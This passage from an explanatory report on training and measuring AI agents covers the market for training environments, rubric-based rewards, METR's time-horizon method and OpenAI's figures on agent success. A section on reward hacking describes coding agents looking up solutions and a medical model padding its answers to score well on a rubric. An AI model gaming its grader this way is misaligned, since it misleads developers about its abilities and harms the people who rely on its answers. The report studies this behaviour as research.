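These sales cover all kinds of data work, including tests and ordinary labelling, so adding them up would overstate spending on environments. Mercor's customers pay it $3 billion, according to its chief executive, but most of that goes to the experts. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* puts the experts' share at 60% to 70%, which would leave Mercor with $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a year before its other costs.

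The firmest figure for Mercor's revenue is $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It comes from a financial document obtained by The Information and relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. A handful of AI developers therefore decide most of what Mercor's experts work on. Mercor, which also wrote the APEX-Agents test, is adding simulated workplaces to its expert data. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

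A seller can offer the same environment to several developers at almost no extra cost, so exclusive use costs four to five times as much. A developer that buys an environment that a rival has already tested avoids paying to repeat some of the rival's mistakes. Chinese developers also buy environments. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* cites industry estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, though this figure also covers more than environments.

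Developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training methods secret. After hackers claimed in March 2026 to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, Meta paused its contracts with the company. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter links the pause to fears that the breach had exposed how developers train their models.

### Why checkable work improves first

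A verifiable task is one whose result a developer can check quickly and cheaply, for example by running tests on a program. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of these checks. Running 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks produces 64,000 results to grade. At an hour per result, which is less than GDPval's experts needed for one comparison, grading them would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. A computer, however, can run 64,000 short tests in very little time.

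Programming also has ready-made tasks. ChinaTalk describes data companies buying firms' code archives, which contain old bugs and the engineers' fixes. A developer can give the model the code from before a fix and test whether the model finds the bug. Most legal advice leaves no comparable record of which answer was right.

Recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. On those three, models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. However, developers had also started giving models more computing time to answer, so the study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

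The fourth measure showed no speed-up, even though it also involves writing code that a computer can score. It allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasised in training. This suggests that work that is easy to check may not show a speed-up unless developers also train models for it. The evidence is weak because the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

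Automatic checks can also be wrong. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using the programming test SWE-bench Verified after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so the sample was not random. Still, similar faults in a training task would lower a model's score for correct work. Even a sound test may miss part of the job, such as whether the program is well designed and easy to maintain.

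### Do the gains carry over to work that is hard to grade?

One view is that practice on tasks with checkable answers builds habits that are useful in other work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that models trained on many such tasks develop strategies that look to people like reasoning. Breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and backing out of a mistake should help with writing a legal memo as well as a program.

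People who sell and use the training data are more cautious. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's work on agents and environments, told Kantrowitz that some skills do carry over but that "there are fundamental limitations". An environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well than others. Scale and the founder both earn money from more specialised tasks, so they have an interest in this view. But developers are paying for those tasks, and they would have little reason to if practice on code were enough. Some skills probably carry over, but not enough to make training in each field unnecessary.

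Developers have therefore tried to make hard-to-grade work trainable by using a rubric as the grader. The model receives the share of the total weight that its answer earns:

reward = (weight of wanted features present + weight of listed faults avoided) ÷ total weight

The invoice agent described earlier sent a demand to a customer who had already paid, and it earned 18 of 28 points, a reward of 0.64. A second attempt that left that customer out but didn't log the reminders would earn 25 of 28, or 0.89. All-or-nothing grading would give both attempts zero, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. With the rubric, the update favours the second attempt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) pursues this approach for agents.

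Research on such rewards grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Viswanathan and colleagues generated a checklist for each instruction and used it to pick better and worse answers for training, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). That paper's own method compares answers in pairs, using criteria adapted to each pair. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another uses it to judge two answers. The judge is rewarded for choosing the answer already labelled as better, so the method still depends on good labels.

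*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an experiment that combined rewards from automatic checks on problems with fixed answers with rewards from rubrics on open questions. The combination did better than either type of reward alone. This supports using rubrics alongside checkable tasks, but it doesn't show how much rubrics can improve a model at work that has no checkable part.

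### Learning to satisfy the grader

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A coding agent may look up the solution, or find the repair in a later version of the same code. Training reinforces this just as it would an honest solution, so the model becomes more likely to do it again. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said that the most important quality of a training environment is that it resists reward hacking, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

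In open-ended work, reward hacking can look like diligence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with another AI model grading the answers against rubrics. Three stronger models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

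After training, the model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This probably happened because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Experts can more easily list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead, so a model can gain points by adding material that a patient or client would be better off without.

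The grader in that run was fairly accurate, agreeing with the three judges on about 92% of criteria. A cheaper grader added another problem, because it often gave credit for unmet criteria, such as a two-part requirement of which the answer covered only half. By the end of the medical training run, all three judges rejected 65% of the points that this grader had newly awarded, up from 39% near the start. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better grader therefore reduced false credit, but it couldn't apply penalties that the rubric lacked.

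The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale, which sells training data, shows that a higher rubric score can accompany worse work. It doesn't show how often this happens at OpenAI or Anthropic, because it used models far smaller than the leading ones, AI judges instead of clients, and single answers instead of long office tasks. Developers still need to check progress with people or tests that played no part in the training.

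### Which professions advance first

Developers choose which tasks to train models on partly by what customers will pay for and partly by what can be graded. A founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that office workflows such as expense reports and customer records were about to "explode" because they meet both conditions. Rane sees developers specialising, some in programming and others in business or consumer tasks. If so, two models of similar general ability could differ widely in how well they do an accountant's work.

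Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, expects "every job in the economy" to need its own reliable agent, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). A large developer could easily afford the training tasks for one job, since a thousand tasks at $2,000 each cost $2 million, even with a similar sum for computing. A trustworthy grader is harder to obtain. Programmers, bookkeepers and analysts produce much of their work on a computer, in a form that others can check the same day, so agents should improve at these jobs early. Progress should be slower where the quality of the work becomes clear only months later or depends on a conversation, as with a negotiator's concessions or a manager's choice of whom to hire. Tasks within a single profession can differ in the same way. An agent can practise finding a clause in a contract thousands of times against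 a known answer, but there is no such answer for whether the client should sign.

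## How fast is the length of task that agents can finish growing?

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR rates AI models by the length of software task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The length that leading models can manage grew from about four minutes in March 2023 to roughly a working week in November 2026, and has lately doubled about every 3.6 months. These figures apply mainly to tasks that a program can score. METR has only begun to test work that calls for judgement, and models still do worse than people at it.

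### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. By 2026 METR's set held 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR turns these tasks into a horizon:

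1. METR has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and times them. A scoring program decides whether each attempt succeeded.
2. It combines the times of the successful attempts into one figure, the task's human time, using a geometric mean. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours.
3. It runs each model on the same task several times without help and records every run as a pass or a fail. The model's own running time doesn't count.
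4. It fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success for any human time.

METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. It also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones:

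ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at a 50% success rate (odds of 1 to 1) and 1.39 at 80% (odds of 4 to 1). A stronger model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right side zero, which is 2 to the power α ÷ β.

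For example, if Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, then halving the task length 2.37 times raises the log-odds of success from 0 to 1.39. β is therefore 1.39 ÷ 2.37, or about 0.59. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of 4.60, so the task length must be halved about 7.8 times (4.60 ÷ 0.59), from 16 hours to roughly four minutes.

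In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours rather than 3.1. The table shows how much that small difference matters at high success rates.

| Success rate | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours | Task length if the 80% horizon is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 71 minutes | 107 minutes |
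| 95% | 29 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

The 99% figures extrapolate far beyond the data. In 100 runs, a model with a 99% success rate fails about once, and that one failure could come from a faulty task. The formula can also give perverse results. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, "at least 16 hours". If the true figure were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop below two minutes, even though the model would be better at long tasks. The estimates in the middle of the table are more reliable. On either version of the curve, the model fails between one in 17 and one in 11 tasks that take a person an hour.

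Models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the model either passed every run or failed every run. METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. So the horizon mostly reflects which tasks a model can do at all, and retrying a failed task helps less than the average success rate suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues from METR's repeated runs that the curve alone also can't identify how often an agent fails as it works through a task.

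### From minutes to a day's work

The table lists horizons that METR published up to spring 2026. Most come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR changed its task set during this period, so neighbouring rows are only roughly comparable.

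| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on the period measured. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and recalculated. Over the whole series, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019, METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, but recent models had improved faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, puts the new growth rate at about ten times a year, compared with about 3.3 times a year for a seven-month doubling time. METR had suspected a speed-up in its original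 paper, but had evidence from only six models.

The recent pace is hard to estimate because the latest measurements are so imprecise. The measured task length rose from three hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released six months later, which gives a doubling time of three months. However, Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours the doubling time would be about eight months, and at 66 hours about six weeks.

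The interval is so wide because METR had run out of hard tasks. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. METR (2025) said that the tasks behind its original calculations mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it was building longer ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit. Mythos Preview, in May 2026, was the last model on the old chart. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the organisation has limited capacity and may skip some releases, so gaps in the series don't always have a technical cause.

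### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of publicly available models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

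The leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes this figure from The Information, which names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that have reached it. He gives no success rate. If the figure is the 50% horizon, as METR's headline numbers usually are, Astra fails about half of tasks of that length.

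Faisal also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, which matches the rate given in the commentary on the January figures. That commentary predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable part of their computing budget on reinforcement learning. The November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

At this pace, a rise from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week takes just under five months. That roughly matches the time between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, but the comparison is imprecise because METR measured the two models on different task sets and the 16 hours was a lower bound. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is consistent with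 the 40-hour figure, but Todd's method assumes that the past relationship between such scores and METR's horizons still holds.

The main weakness of the new figures is that most of the human times are estimates. People did most of the old tasks, but timing people on very long ones is expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of work for one full-time employee. Estimating the times costs much less, but any error in them makes the measured horizon wrong too. If METR's experts thought a set of tasks would take a week and skilled people could finish them in three days, then a model with a measured horizon of one week really has a horizon of three days.

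A steady error of this kind would change the horizons without changing the doubling time. The growth rate would be wrong only if the estimates got better or worse as tasks got longer. That is a real possibility, because people have more experience estimating a day's programming work than a month's.

Agents have far shorter time horizons on the tasks that staff inside AI companies give them. For an 80% success rate, Naam estimates the horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

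### METR's tests of judgement

The new task set also includes work with no answer key. Deciding what to study next, for example, is an important part of AI research, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Models are harder to train for this kind of work, for reasons given in the previous section, so rapid progress on programming tasks may not carry over to it.

In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for use in its own research, and METR researchers scored the designs. The task is demanding because a useful evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard to pass by taking shortcuts and give researchers new information. It is also realistic because the scorers design evaluations for a living and would be the ones using the evaluations.

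Newsroom America and Faisal both report that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use. Both also quote METR as saying that newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, performed "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar may have marked competent work, while METR's staff would adopt only a design that was better than their own ideas, which would explain how a design could be above the bar and still not be useful. Faisal's summary that "no model cleared the bar" is harder to reconcile with METR's wording and is probably too strong.

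In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Language models can easily write a plausible argument, but this task requires them to tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good. The same ability would help an agent choose between research proposals or spot the weak step in its own reasoning.

These results show models improving at judgement, but they don't give a rate of improvement. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are positions on a ranking, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR also has only a few such tasks, and scores in the evaluation-design test depend on what one organisation's staff find useful. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are inherently much harder to study, and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised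 claims about AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the outcome.

### What critics say about the measure

#### The choice of tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI could soon replace office workers. Much of his case rests on differences that METR's original paper itself listed between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. On most tasks an agent can simply try again, unlike an engineer who has deleted a company's customer records.

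The tasks also resemble the checkable programming work that AI developers train on, so a model may improve faster on them than on the rest of an engineer's job. Naam argues that benchmark researchers in general choose tidier problems than people meet at work, because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

METR accepts much of this criticism and added the open-ended tasks in its November update in response. The criticism applies most to people who read the horizon as the length of any job an agent can take over, and less to the trend itself. A model that moves from three-hour to 12-hour tasks of the same kind has become much better at them, and many businesses pay for software work that can be checked by running tests. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart.

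#### The human times

Witkin also objects that METR timed very few people, mostly from its own professional circle. The choice of people matters because those familiar with a task can finish it much faster. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. A 16-hour task might then take the right expert less than two hours.

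*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post with public code, tested how much errors in the times humans take to complete tasks affect METR's results. METR treats each human time as exact, even if it rests on only a few attempts or on an estimate. When the reanalysis allowed these times to vary, the confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

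Some errors would shift the horizons themselves considerably. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes the tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who fail are often those who would have needed longest. Counting these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

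The doubling time is more stable because most of these errors affect old and new models alike. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler points out a possible exception, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. Suppose an average engineer needs 16 hours for tasks that METR's best people finished in eight. Because the newest models are the ones that complete such tasks, their horizons would be longer than METR reports, and progress would be faster than METR's chart shows. The public data can't settle this, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

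#### The shape of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could be steep in some places and flat in others:

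ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

When fitted to the data, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, the time a task takes a human is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

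To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this for each group and compared the predictions with those of a simpler METR-style model. The flexible curve did better on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. METR had already tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian used one curve for all 26, which gave them much more data to determine its shape.

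Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and the formula can't have created it because it doesn't use release dates. They also calculated a simple ability score for each model, based on α, and found that after rescaling it was almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of how capable the models are, even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate. The flat stretch mostly affects models from 2023 and 2024, which newer models have long since overtaken.

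But it does matter for the 99% horizons worked out earlier. Four minutes and ten minutes both fall within the flat stretch, where a small change in difficulty corresponds to a large change in human time. This is another reason not to quote such a figure as a measurement.

The larger concern is that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the old data stopped. A month-long task may be much harder than a week-long one, because an early mistake has more time to spread. Or it may be mostly a series of week-long tasks, and so only slightly harder for an agent that can already do one of them. In that case, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little real improvement. METR's November task set reaches into this range, but its human times are mostly estimates, which makes it harder to establish how difficulty rises with task length.

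### Time horizons outside software

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This relationship is strong overall in METR's software tasks, but it may not hold for other work, because a task can take a person a long time without being difficult. Copying 5,000 addresses by hand takes days, but a program can do it in seconds. Choosing between two job candidates may take a person only an hour, yet it may be beyond an agent that can complete a week-long software task.

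There is little evidence on the measure outside software, and most of it is unfavourable. Kwa and Cheng of METR tried the method on other kinds of task in a 2025 study cited by Nguyen and Fithian. For questions about videos, they found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it, and concluded that the horizon was not a sound measure there. A 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, by Mertens and colleagues, also found that the time people take predicted AI success poorly.

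AI may still be making substantial progress in those fields, but hours are a poor unit for measuring it. Researchers can instead rank tasks by how many models fail them and give each model a score, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Such a score is harder to interpret, since a gain of five points doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work. But a figure in hours would be misleading for a field such as law or consulting unless someone had first shown that longer tasks there are reliably harder for AI.

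## How much software and AI research work do agents do on their own?

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The agents did far better at watching a training run for problems than at writing code for large systems. People still chose what to research. In ordinary software work, developers who use AI produce much more code, but the number of finished releases has grown much less.

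### What developers produce with AI

The usual unit for counting developers' output is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting it. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request can fix a typing error or add a major feature, so twice as many may not mean twice as much useful software.

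Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases, the versions that developers publish for users, rose by 30%. At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may be of little value. But even if all of it were good, releases would rise less than coding activity, because a release also needs design, review and testing. For example, if writing code made up 40% of the work on a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while nothing else changed, the whole release would take 74% as long, which would allow about 35% more releases.

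Developers are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Each developer listed tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do list and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task (Second Thoughts, *Not So Fast*).

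The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

That result comes from a small group of people who knew their projects very well and used tools, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that developers have since replaced. It is therefore weak evidence of how fast people work with the agents of late 2026. The gap between what people believed and what was measured still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

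In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. They estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and two times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, probably because they remembered the trial. The March 2025 estimate falls in the period when the trial found a slowdown. The two studies covered different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason to treat the later figures with caution.

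Agents can do large amounts of programming when the conditions suit them. In 11 days, agents supervised by people ported 535,496 lines of code in Bun, the JavaScript software that Anthropic bought in December 2025. Porting a program means rewriting it for another programming language or system without changing what it does.

Porting a program suits agents because the old version already defines what the new one should do. Developers can run the same tests on both versions to see where they differ, and can divide the work into many small pieces for agents to translate in parallel. A new product has no such reference, and someone has to find out what customers want and decide which features to build. The speed of the Bun port is therefore a poor guide to how fast agents could build a new product. It also doesn't measure what agents do alone, since people were there to correct them.

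### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents' success at an AI company's own work. It released the first set on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). A second report with the same main title, published on 18 November, updates those figures and covers March to October.

OpenAI uses another AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded, and groups tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person. In the September report, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If 20 of 100 sessions were unclear and the agent succeeded in 37 of the other 80, OpenAI would report a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

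The two reports also count success differently. The September rates included tasks in which a researcher stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November headline figures count a task as a success only if the agent completed it on its own. On that stricter measure, the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

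In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the definition lets the system ask for help and doesn't require it to succeed most of the time.

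#### Differences between kinds of work

The next table gives estimated success without human help between 1 August and 18 October. All the figures come from OpenAI's November report, some as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication and analysis are broad categories, so they may overlap with narrower ones.

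| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Agents do best when they read information and report on it, and worst when they must build something that works inside a large system. To monitor a training run, for example, an agent reads measurements and raises an alarm if they look wrong. But when an agent changes the code for serving models, the change has to fit the rest of the system, and one wrong assumption can make it useless. If monitoring jobs tend to be shorter, that may also explain part of the gap.

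The 29% success rate for building training environments means agents can't yet build most of them without human help. This matters beyond OpenAI's own work because developers pay a lot for these environments.

Other evidence supports the high score for technical questions. OpenAI's researchers used to get help with failing experiments at office hours run by colleagues. Several teams reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people began posting those questions instead.

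#### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%. At the success rates in the table, agents would succeed 52% of the time if researchers divided their requests equally between monitoring runs and writing serving code. If researchers moved to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

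Changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the success rate. The September report found that between January and August, use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But it also found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this distortion, but doesn't account for differences between kinds of work. Better agents probably account for much of the rise, since the success rate at least doubled in both length bands, but it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of the rise is due to them.

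#### How much researchers use agents

The amount of work agents attempt has grown faster than their success rate. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That equals about two agents working around the clock for each researcher. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during their busiest periods, and over 10% ran at least 16.

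At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. The 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists several possible reasons OpenAI gives for the increase, including a move to more expensive models and changes in how agents behave. The dollar figures therefore don't measure the amount of research done or the number of tasks attempted.

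Such heavy use can also lower the measured success rate. A researcher who can start 16 agents at once loses little by giving one of them a task it will probably fail. Some of the failures in OpenAI's data may come from tasks like this that nobody would have assigned to a colleague.

### How long are the tasks that agents finish reliably?

Naam argues that work inside AI companies shows how much tests overstate agents' abilities. He bases this on the estimates mentioned earlier, that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

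The Google estimate comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, announced in September 2026. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it shows no trend. For comparison, Naam converts the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons. At 80% success, these are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times his figure for the company, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times his figure.

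#### Why success falls slowly with length

An 80% success rate at 16 minutes is consistent with OpenAI's 46% at two to four hours, which is more than ten times as long, if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's data suggest that it does. In October, the success rate fell only from 46% to 35% when task length doubled from about three hours to about six.

METR's formula, described in the previous section, can extend this pattern to shorter tasks. Success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.46. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which is 1.55 higher than at 46%. Reaching it takes about 3.4 halvings of task length, from three hours to 17 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for March.

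| Month | Success at about 3 hours | Success at about 6 hours | Implied length at 50% success | Implied length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 20 minutes | 17 minutes |

The last two columns are rough because they extend a line through only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie far from both points. But they help explain why people disagree about how fast agents are improving. The length of task that agents finish half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest tests. But the length of task they finish 80% of the time barely changed.

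Naam also finds that the length of task agents at OpenAI can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The calculation supports him at that success rate. The conclusion depends on the rate chosen, however, because agents became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. A researcher who can spot a bad result in a minute gains a lot from an agent that finishes half of its two-hour tasks. An agent that works unsupervised needs a success rate much higher than 50%, and probably higher than 80%.

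#### Failures that have little to do with length

Before arriving at the 16-minute figure, Naam raised OpenAI's reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use. Such problems can make a ten-minute task fail as easily as a three-hour one, so they lower the success rate on short tasks, where an agent would otherwise rarely fail.

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is very sensitive to this correction. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones has a measured success rate of 72%. On the October line in the table, success falls to 72% at about 34 minutes, so correcting for the impossible requests would double the 80% length from 17 minutes to 34. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% overall.

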